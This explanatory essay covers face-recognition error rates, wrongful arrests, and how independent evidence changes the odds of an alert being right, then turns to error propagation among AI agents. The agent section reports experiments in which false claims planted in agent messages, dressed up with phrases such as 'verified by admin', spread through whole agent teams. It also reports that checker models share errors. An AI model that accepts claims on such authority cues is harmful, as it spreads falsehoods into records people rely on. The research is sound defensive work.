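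Accuracy still varies between demographic groups. NIST tested this by searching a database of 727,975 medium-quality border photographs, of about 350,000 people, with 858,098 high-quality visa-style photographs. It used one threshold per algorithm for all groups, set so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. The database held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

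NIST finds that most algorithms produce more false positives for women, people of Asian and African origin, and the old and very young. These differences appear even with high-quality photographs, so better cameras won't remove them. NIST suggests setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate. Suppliers often recommend thresholds based on their own trials, which may have involved a different mix of people.

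### The UK police database test

The Police National Database, which British police forces use to share intelligence, holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software came from the German company Cognitec and dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The results are therefore for an old algorithm that was still in service.

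For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and put one picture of each among about 180,000 custody images. They then searched the collection with the volunteers' other pictures. Without a similarity threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The testers also removed the volunteer's picture and searched again with a threshold, to see what happens when the person isn't in the collection.

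| Threshold | Searches for an absent person that returned somebody | Searches that found the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. According to the laboratory's figures, reaching that rate requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a wrong face 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.0% for white men. The people at risk are those the search wrongly returns, most of whom belong to the same group as the person in the search photo.

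At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives in any group, but it missed more people. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased version after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects.

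The real database holds 19 million faces, about a hundred times more than the 180,000 in the test, so the test result can't be applied to it directly. If false positives grow in proportion, a threshold of 0.80 would return nearly three wrong candidates per search. If the culprit is in the database half the time, only about 15% of candidates would be right at that threshold, compared with about 70% at 0.85. These are rough estimates, because Cognitec's false positives may grow more slowly than the database and the real database has a different mix of people.

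The Home Office has since bought a newer algorithm, made by Idemia, and says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Trained operators review every result from the database, and police guidance treats a match as intelligence that needs corroboration.

### What poor images change

The laboratory's volunteers posed for their pictures, which were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police more often have footage from security cameras, phones, dashcams or doorbells. Critics have also complained that NIST's test images are unlike those police usually have, and NIST accepts that its images don't include every kind of defect found in real use.

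Blur, poor light and odd angles clearly increase missed matches. So does aging between photos, especially for people first photographed when young. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose database photos were taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers.

The effect on false positives is less certain. According to NIST's 2025 explanation, poor photographs may raise or lower them, depending on the algorithm. In a 2026 talk, Grother reported that software can give two different people a high match score when a face is only 32 by 24 pixels. False matches also rose as faces turned away from the camera.

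Twins and siblings are a problem even with perfect pictures. The British test included one pair of identical twins. The software never confused them, but it scored them against each other as high as two pictures of the same person. If only one twin is in the database, a search for the other will probably return the wrong twin at any useful threshold.

Suppose a poor photo lowers the hit rate from 90% to 50% and makes false matches ten times as common. In the ten-million-face example, the share of correct candidates falls from 82% to 20%, even though the database, software and threshold are unchanged.

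## Whether later evidence is independent of the first alert

Even a weak alert can lead to a sound decision if somebody first checks it against other evidence. The value of the check depends on what it would have shown if the alert had been wrong. For example, the Plymouth officer's lookup of 34DTM could only return the same entry that had triggered the alert, so it added no new evidence.

Later evidence is independent of the first alert if it would probably have come out differently had the alert been wrong. Arrests that follow facial recognition matches are useful for studying this because in several, police had a second piece of evidence that pointed to the same innocent person.

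### What a second check does to the odds

An alert's odds of being right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. In the earlier example, a search through ten million faces with a false match rate of one in a million returned, on average, 0.45 right candidates and 10 wrong ones. Each candidate's odds of being right were therefore 0.045, which is a chance of about 4%.

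Suppose somebody then runs a second check. Let a be the chance that it confirms a true alert, and b the chance that it confirms a false one. If the check does confirm the alert:

new odds = old odds × a/b

The check is very useful only if b is much smaller than a. The relevant value of b is the one for false alerts that reach the check, which can be much harder to tell from true alerts than a person picked at random would be.

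Suppose many such searches produce 1,045 candidates, 45 of them right. An independent check, perhaps against location records, confirms 80% of the right candidates and 4% of the wrong ones, so a/b is 20. A check that nearly always agrees with the software confirms 80% of the right candidates and 70% of the wrong ones.

| Checks a candidate must pass | Right candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Chance that a remaining candidate is right |
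|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| One that nearly always agrees | 36 | 700 | 5% |
| Five that nearly always agree | 15 | 168 | 8% |
| One independent check | 36 | 40 | 47% |
| Two independent checks | 28.8 | 1.6 | 95% |

Errors cancel in the last row because a wrong candidate would have to pass two unrelated tests by accident. This requires the two checks to be independent of each other as well as of the alert. Two records from the same phone don't meet that requirement, though phone records and a friend's word probably do.

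Each check in the table also wrongly rules out a fifth of the culprits who reach it, so two independent checks rule out more than a third of them. Five checks that nearly always agree rule out two-thirds of the culprits, and 92% of the people who remain are still innocent. Adding weak confirmations is about the worst thing an investigator can do here, even though it makes the file look thorough.

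A failed check also changes the odds, multiplying them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). Failing the independent check would cut a candidate's chance of being the culprit from 4% to under 1%. An investigator who keeps the checks that agree and drops the ones that don't will end up more confident than the full evidence justifies.

### Why a photo line-up repeats the match

In a photo line-up, police show a witness a picture of the suspect among pictures of fillers, people they know to be innocent. Suppose police suspect an innocent man because of an old grudge. He is no more likely than the fillers to look like the culprit, so a witness who is guessing among six pictures will pick him one time in six. If witnesses recognise a guilty suspect 80% of the time, a/b is about 5, which makes the line-up reasonably good evidence.

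After a face match, the same line-up is much weaker evidence. The software chose the man because he looks like the culprit, and police then choose fillers who resemble the man. If he is innocent, he will still usually be the closest of the six to the face the witness remembers, so b rises towards a. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, makes this argument in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on behalf of a Florida man, Robert Dillon, writing that the witness's choice "does not corroborate the FRT [facial recognition technology] match; it merely repeats it".

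The 70% in the table is an assumption, but a lower figure doesn't change the result much. If witnesses picked innocent lookalikes only 40% of the time, a/b would be 2 and the chance would rise from 4% to 8%. The real rate can't be estimated from known wrongful arrests, because when a witness rejects a lookalike, there is usually no arrest.

Police could choose fillers for their resemblance to the person in the footage rather than to the suspect. This should help, though the officer assembling the line-up doesn't have millions of faces to choose from, as the software did.

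An officer who compares the two faces by eye has the same problem. The officer is repeating a comparison the software has already made, usually knowing its result. The ACLU cites simulated tasks on which even professional face examiners were wrong about 30% of the time. If that meant accepting 70% of right candidates and 30% of wrong ones, an examiner's approval would raise the chance of a correct match in the example from 4% to a little under 10%.

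Looking at the rest of the body is more useful, because face search does not use it. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, list differences that police overlooked in other wrongful arrests: Michael Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, Porcha Woodruff was heavily pregnant, and Trevis Williams was seventy pounds heavier and eight inches taller than the suspect.

### Robert Dillon

Most of what is public about Dillon's case comes from his complaint, so it is one side's account. The complaint quotes police records in some places and in others states what his lawyers believe but can't yet prove.

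Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. The next day an officer attached two phone photographs to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer took them by photographing a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. They describe the face as low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

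The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the man to neighbouring forces. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run them through a face recognition program. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe the sergeant didn't tell him how many other candidates the search had returned, how they had scored, or how poor the picture was.

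A third agency, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, runs FACES, a database that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022 and could be searched by nearly 200 police agencies. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification* reports that the original lawsuit alleged the pictures went through FACES. In the amended lawsuit, the lawyers' account of the search mentions only "an FRT database", and the Pinellas sheriff is no longer a defendant.

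O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, says he told O'Connell that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell answered that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. This first confirmation came from comparing the same two faces again.

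In the line-up that followed on 10 January, the restaurant's manager picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been working that night but was too busy to take in everything the man said to the girl. Police never showed the girl any photographs.

In November, before the face search, the manager had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer. Of her two pieces of evidence, this was the only one the search couldn't have influenced, and it suggested that the man wasn't Dillon, who lived five hours' drive away.

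The plate search did too. The day before the line-up, O'Connell had asked for plate-reader records of Dillon's two vehicles around the date of the incident. The results came back two days after the line-up and showed that no reader in the county had recorded either vehicle. This doesn't prove much by itself, since Dillon could have come in another car or missed the cameras. But suppose the readers had a 60% chance of catching one of his vehicles if he had been there. A blank result would then multiply the odds by 0.4 and reduce a 5% chance to about 2%.

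O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024, after six months with no entries in the case record. He cited the 93% score and the line-up, and described the man the manager had picked as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge reading that would see two sources in agreement. According to the complaint, O'Connell left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. The judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy from a fourth agency arrested Dillon on 26 August and told him "it's all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

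The man collected food without ordering at the counter, so the lawyers think he had ordered online or through the McDonald's app. That would have left a payment record, a phone number or an email address, but they believe nobody asked for it. This would have been a better line of inquiry because such a record comes from the crime rather than from the candidate, so it could have identified the culprit or cleared Dillon.

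All three agencies have said, in effect, that a face match isn't enough. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone offered one as grounds for arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas office said its results are never "matches" and that the police had been wrong to rely on a result alone. Jacksonville Beach already had a written rule requiring officers to make their own "identity determination", though it added that prosecutors decide whether a warrant goes ahead. As the lawyers point out, the rule doesn't define that determination, and an officer could reasonably think a line-up satisfied the rule.

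### Angela Lipps

In spring 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures collected from the internet, and it returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, West Fargo's police regarded her as "a potential suspect with similar features" and told CNN that they hadn't had enough evidence to charge anybody in their own case. They still passed the lead on to Fargo police.

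Fargo's detectives then treated the search result as stronger evidence than it was. Their chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said they had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance photographs as well as the card. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* also quotes him saying that the card "was assumed to be the same one" used in a Fargo incident on 9 May. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that the charging documents said face recognition had identified Lipps as the suspect in the surveillance videos, although by Zibolski's account West Fargo had searched only with the card.

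Zibolski told CNN that his investigators had also taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI". The step on public record is a detective's visual comparison of the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The comparison was independent of AI in the sense that a person made it without software, but it wasn't independent of the match. Lipps says in her lawsuit that Clearview had found her through a social media photograph, so the detective may even have been looking at the picture the software had picked.

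The video was at least a new image of the culprit, and carefully comparing it with Lipps might have ruled her out. Lipps says her build, facial features and tattoos differ from those of the woman in the video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July 2025. She spent more than three months in jail there before her transfer to Fargo, where her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She went free on Christmas Eve. The face match doesn't account for all of her time in jail because, according to her own complaint, the Tennessee authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences.

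The city's position has changed. In mid-March 2026 Zibolski defended the investigation in an interview (WDAY Radio, *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*). On 24 March he acknowledged "a few" errors, but no malice. Lipps's lawyers replied that they had seen no sign that anybody checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota (KFGO, *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation*, 2026). She sued the city and a detective in September for $10 million. The city's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the judge to dismiss the case for good (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

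Fargo has since sent its surveillance photographs to a state intelligence centre with trained face-search staff, and the centre has returned the names of other potential suspects. Those names are also alerts, and they need the same independent checks that Lipps's name needed.

### When one match looks like several sources

A second warrant can add no independent evidence to the first. In 2022 a detective in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, used Clearview's facial recognition to identify Randal Quran Reid as a handbag thief, and obtained a warrant with an affidavit that mentioned only "a credible source". Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Baton Rouge detective then used the same identification to get a warrant for a similar theft. Anyone looking Reid up would have found two police forces that wanted him, both because of a single search.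 Reid had never been to Louisiana, and phone records later placed him in Georgia. He spent six days in jail and accepted $200,000 in a settlement in which the sheriff's office admitted no fault.

After a series of bank frauds in Maryland, a bank's investigator sent a security-camera image to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who is from Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation, so the first county's suspicion replaced the software match as evidence. Williams spent six months in jail, according to Yu and Wessler, whose organisation has taken up her case.

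A receiver can't judge whether two items are independent without knowing where each came from. The easiest protection is to pass the origin along with the claim, for example "face search of one image, by an unknown person, unconfirmed". Two items that trace back to the same search count as one piece of evidence.

### How many cases there are, and what the police say

By June 2026, 15 people in the United States were publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after an incorrect face match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In more than half of the cases, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a photo line-up.

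The true number is certainly higher than 15. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026, and Christopher Gatlin's case in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. A case can be counted only if the person finds out that police used a face search, which is hard when the affidavit mentions "a credible source". Willie Lynch isn't among the 15. Jacksonville detectives arrested him in 2015 after a low-confidence FACES result, and he always maintained that the match was false, but he didn't get the pre-trial disclosure he needed to challenge it.

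The error rate can't be calculated from this count without the number of arrests that follow correct matches. Police say that matches are only leads, and that leads solve crimes. When ten detainees escaped from a New Orleans jail in 2025, a hit from a private camera network helped police recapture one of them, but a single recapture doesn't establish a success rate. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that police are adopting such technology with little evidence of how well it works, and that they have only "vendor promises" to rely on.

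The arithmetic supports the police argument up to a point. In the ten-million-face example, each person in the database had about one chance in 20 million of being the culprit before the search, and each candidate had about one chance in 23 after it. The search multiplied the odds by 900,000, far more than any witness could, and a detective can realistically look into 23 people. A candidate is therefore an excellent lead, although 22 times out of 23 it is the wrong person. Better software and a clearer picture improve these odds a great deal, but a detective with a single match seldom knows what the odds are for that match.

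### Robert Williams and the Detroit rule

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after an incorrect face match and a photo line-up, and held him for about thirty hours. His case was the first of the 15 to become public, in June 2020. Detroit police had already arrested Michael Oliver in the same way in July 2019, and they arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, so Williams's arrest was not the isolated mistake that supporters of the technology called it.

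Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit officers may no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. Indiana has since put a similar rule into state law. Many police forces already forbade arrests based on a face match alone, but adding a line-up satisfied that rule. Detroit's rule treats the match and the line-up as roughly one piece of evidence and requires another, which the odds calculation supports. How well the rule protects people depends on that other evidence. An officer's opinion that the two faces look alike would add very little.

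It's too early to tell whether the rule has worked. Of the 15 known wrongful arrests, Detroit police made none after the settlement, while forces elsewhere have made at least five since then. But Detroit had only three in about four years before it, and at that rate two years without one would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time. Detroit also had no known case in the year before the settlement. These cases surface slowly, so a wrongful arrest from 2025 might not be public yet.

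### What counts as independent

An item on a person's file isn't independent of the first alert if it would probably have shown the same thing for an innocent lookalike.

| Evidence | Independent of a face match? | Why, and what to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location, card purchases, receipts, location-tagged posts | Yes | An innocent lookalike was probably somewhere else. Somebody else may have had the phone or card. |
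| Plate-reader records | Yes | A hit near the scene says much more than a blank result. |
| Traces the culprit left, such as an app order, a name on a cheque, fingerprints or DNA | Yes | They come from the crime, not from the candidate. |
| An alibi | Yes | A relative's word is weaker than a work record. |
| Height, build, tattoos | Mostly | Face search ignores them. The officer should note the culprit's before seeing the candidate's. |
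| A witness's statement from before the search | Yes | The match can't have influenced it. |
| A photo line-up that includes the match | Hardly | The software has already picked the person for looking like the culprit. |
| An officer's comparison of the faces | Hardly | It repeats the software's comparison. |
| A second face search with the same picture | Hardly | A real lookalike may fool both programs. |
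| Another force's warrant or suspicion | Only if it has other grounds | It may rest on the same match. |
| A criminal record | Hardly, if the search used custody photographs | Nearly everyone in such a database has been arrested before. |

Investigators often don't wait for independent evidence that they could obtain. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 while fingerprint and DNA analysis that would have pointed to somebody else was still under way. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had a verifiable alibi placing him miles from the scene.

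Fargo's new rules show how a list of approved checks can easily blur the distinction between independent evidence and evidence that depends on the first match. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which took effect in March, requires a supervisor to review each case before it goes to a prosecutor, to ensure that "additional independent investigative steps and evidence" support the match. This would probably have helped Lipps. The policy lists interviews, phone data, bank records and a "review of open social media accounts" as examples of further checks. Reading Lipps's posts to find out where she was in May 2025 would have been an independent check. Her detective instead looked through her photographs to see whether she resembled the woman in the video, which was not independent of the match but would still count as a review of her social media.

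## When the receiving system is an AI agent

A fixed rule, such as a registrar's deadline for unanswered notices, treats every alert of the same type alike. An AI agent instead reads the alert's text, interprets it and picks the action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat.

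Using an AI agent as the receiving system can be an improvement. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 tasks for *OrchestraBench* and compared ways of sending each one to the right kind of handling. In ten tasks, the labels were missing or misleading, but the description made the intent clear. A program that followed the labels got all ten wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all ten right by reading the descriptions, but so did a simple text-matching program that read them. The gain came from reading the whole message. Similarly, an agent that read a phishing report and opened the page might notice that the page linked to the real site.

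The drawback is that agents mostly pass on information as sentences, and sentences easily lose the doubt that came with the original alert.

### How doubt disappears between agents

Suppose a plate reader can't read one character clearly. The first agent writes "possible match with a stolen car, last character unclear". A second agent summarises the day's alerts and writes "match with a stolen car", and a third saves the summary in a case file. A week later, another agent searches the file to check a new alert about the same car and finds the original guess recorded as a fact. People also drop caveats when they pass on results. The face match on Kimberlee Williams reached two Maryland counties as a report that someone had "recognized" her.

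*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how stated uncertainty changes as it moves through a system. In its example, an employee asks an assistant whether a contractor can have an exception to buy a laptop under the travel budget policy. The passages the assistant finds cover employees but say little about contractors. The software can record this gap, use it to trigger another search, or show it to a human reviewer as a warning. But if one component fails to pass on the information about the gap, no later reviewer can restore it. A score can also keep its value while its meaning changes. For example, a measure of how well the evidence supports one answer may later be treated as evidence that the whole system is safe to run.

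*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested what happens when evidence deteriorates before it reaches an agent. It used 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, each with a clean version and three damaged ones: a summary that had lost details, a version with pieces missing, and one with conflicting information. For every version, the language model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited it and handled the escalation, for a total of 720 calls.

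A receiving program can easily check whether such output has the right format, but that check alone is not enough. In Rahman's results, 72% of outputs based on damaged evidence passed it, compared with 48% of those based on clean evidence.

All 141 well-formed audits of damaged cases identified the damage, though six still carried a false-assurance flag. None of the 112 well-formed escalation outputs for damaged cases counted as a recovery. GLM-5.2 itself made the judgements behind these scores, and a result counted as a success only if the model called it valid, so the absence of recoveries may partly reflect the model correctly declining to call bad evidence valid. Still, identifying the damage was not enough to repair it, and an escalation stage needs a source for the missing evidence, such as the original record or a person who can request it.

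Wording can also make a claim seem more certain than it is. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into the messages of agent teams built with LangChain, a popular software framework. On three sets of tasks, a false claim alone reached the final result in no more than about 3% of runs. When the researchers added phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", it reached the final result in 85% to 97% of runs. An alert from an official database carries that kind of authority without any added phrases.

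### How far one error spreads

Chen and colleagues planted one error near the start of a chain of sums in which each stage used the previous stage's result. They ran chains of three to seven stages 750 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted how many later stages went wrong.

| Stages in the chain | Wrong context, conflicting outputs or premature action | Ambiguous instruction | Broken tool | Average, leaving out broken tools |
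|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.7 | 0 | 4.67 |

The rise from 0.93 to 4.67 mainly reflects that longer chains had more stages to corrupt. At every length, the error corrupted between 91% and 93% of the stages it could reach. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is partly built into the design.

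The differences between types of error are more useful. When a tool broke, the agent did the sum by hand, which removed the error. A broken tool is easier to notice than a wrong number, which looks just like a right one. The researchers found much the same pattern with two other Claude models, and when they presented the sums as a loan application passing through four roles. In the loan version, though, the agent recovered from only 70% of tool faults. These results suggest that an upstream system that can't read a plate should report a failure instead of sending its best guess.

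A single agent played every stage in those tests. Xie and colleagues instead tested teams of agents built with six frameworks, including LangChain. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality checker.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where one agent supervises the others, an error planted with the supervisor reached every agent, but an error planted with a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Delay mattered too, because a correction at step two came after one round of contaminated messages and a correction at step six came after nearly four.

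Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those used for epidemics. In each round, β is the chance that an agent picks up the false claim from any one agent that holds it and sends it messages, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. A small error grows at first if

β × λ > δ

where λ measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections). In the fitted models δ was never above 2.5%, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had it. The condition suits teams whose members answer one another. In a strictly one-way chain λ is zero, yet an error can still travel from one end to the other.

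The spread was probably near-total partly because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which carry more authority than an ordinary message. Unsupported claims in ordinary messages usually had no effect.

### The error propagation rate

Counting corrupted stages works when researchers know where the error began and every later stage depends on it. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, propose a more general measure. The *error propagation rate* is the extra probability of an error k steps after a first error:

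EPR(k) = P(error at step t + k, given an error at step t) − P(error at step t + k, given no error at step t)

Suppose a company logs 1,000 alerts that pass through a chain of agents, and the first agent misreads 100 of them. Three steps later, 45 of those 100 cases contain an error, as do 90 of the other 900. EPR(3) is therefore 45% − 10%, or 35 percentage points. An EPR(3) of zero would mean that the first mistake no longer made a difference at that step.

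Zeng and colleagues measured the rate for agents doing simulated household tasks. Ten steps after an error, it was 0.08 for their own system, about 0.3 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5, and over 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini and Claude had nearly the same overall scores on these tasks (43.9 and 42.6), so someone comparing only the scores would have missed the difference.

A rate calculated from ordinary logs can exaggerate how much errors spread. A dirty license plate might cause both a misreading and a later mistake in checking the photograph, without one mistake causing the other. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of driverless cars, separates *primary errors*, which a stage makes by itself, from *propagated errors*, which bad input from an earlier stage triggers.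 Logs don't show which is which, so the researchers inject errors into a simulated car, for example by adding noise to its camera images. If the runs that get an error are chosen at random, any consistent difference between them and the other runs comes from the error.

Experiments that plant errors in a chain of systems are good evidence of what an error does once it is there, but not of how often errors get in. For example, if 2% of alerts contain a hidden error and 90% of hidden errors lead to a wrong action, then 1.8% of alerts lead to a wrong action. Researchers can estimate the 90% in a laboratory, but they have to measure the 2% on the real upstream system.

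Even the 90% figure depends on the set-up. An agent doing a chain of sums can consult nothing outside the chain, while a deployed agent may be able to query a database or ask the sender. Researchers also choose errors that look plausible, unlike many real errors. The ranking of error types probably applies to deployed systems better than the percentages do, since the loan version changed the percentages but mostly kept the ranking.

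### When two models make the same mistake

Having a second model check the first is a limited safeguard because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

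*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Having models discuss their answers may not help either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models correct one another less in groups because they give more persuasive reasons for their answers.

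Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much a second checker adds. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two checkers accepts 10% of false alerts. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, both accept 3.25%. The second checker then accepts about a third of the false alerts that the first accepted, instead of a tenth. That fraction is b in the earlier odds calculation for dependent checks.

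In a test of 15 models, choosing a model from a different family did little to reduce shared errors. The test used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal states. With the first, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

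More accurate checkers help more than less correlated ones. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 reduces shared acceptances from 3.25% to 2.35%. Halving each checker's error rate instead reduces them to 1.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. The tester asks both models whether the plate in the photograph is the listed plate and, separately, whether it is a different plate. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

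### Tested and proposed controls

Chen and colleagues found that retrying a step repaired none of the hidden errors. The wrong information was still there, so the agent repeated the mistake and took longer to reveal it. The agent did much better when it had a trusted copy of the value from before the error and permission to correct what it found. In a small test, it then recovered from 67% of the errors other than broken tools. With the same permission but no trusted copy, it recovered from 8%, no better than with no control. For a plate alert, the trusted copy could be the listing agency's original report.

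Xie and colleagues tested a filter that sits between agents and splits each message into separate claims. The filter compares every claim with a record of confirmed ones and blocks any that contradict it. It can look up evidence for the rest, and it labels whatever it can't confirm as unverified so that agents don't later mistake a guess for a fact. The researchers report that the filter kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. But the filter depends on the confirmed record being correct. It would have passed the incomplete plate behind the Plymouth stop, because the national database had already accepted it.

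Another option is a coordinating agent that checks the others' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared arrangements of agents in 260 combinations of model, task and set-up. Its index of the extra work that errors between agents cause, set at 1 for a single agent, reached 17.2 when agents worked separately and software simply joined their answers together. With a central coordinator, it was 4.4.

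Those figures don't count wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did. Central coordination raised scores by 81% in financial analysis but halved them in a planning game. A coordinator can catch other agents' mistakes, but it can also spread its own widely, as Xie and colleagues' results show.

These tests all took place inside systems that one team controlled. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government in August 2026, consider what happens when agents from different organisations meet. The framework sorts controls by who is able to apply them, and doesn't put them to a trial. It has three tiers:

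- **Singular governance:** one organisation runs every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims pipeline, and can impose any control it likes.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations share a platform or marketplace under agreed rules. Each controls only its own agents, and their interests may conflict.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. Safety then depends on public infrastructure and collective action, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that remain.

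An organisation can now put Xie and colleagues' filter between its own agents. On a shared platform, the members would first have to agree on what counts as confirmed. If a brand-protection firm's agent sends a message to a registrar's agent over the open internet, the registrar can filter the message but can't recover any uncertainty that the firm's agent left out.

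## When actions set off further alerts

The chains described so far end with an action, such as a traffic stop or a suspended website. In other chains, the action changes what automated systems measure, and those systems then raise alerts that trigger more of the same action. For example, a forced sale of shares lowers the price, and the lower price forces other holders to sell.

A correct alert can start such a cascade as easily as a false one. Checking the later alerts against their source does little to stop it, because the price really has fallen and the alerts are accurate. By contrast, a trusted record can correct a single false claim that spreads between AI agents.

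### How large a cascade gets

Suppose each unit of forced selling causes g further units. The first unit causes g more, those cause g² more, and so on:

total selling = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), if g is below 1

At g = 0.5 the total is twice the original sale, at 0.8 it is five times, and at 0.9 it is ten times. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit because each round of selling is at least as large as the last. The cascade continues until holders have nothing left to sell or something outside the loop stops it.

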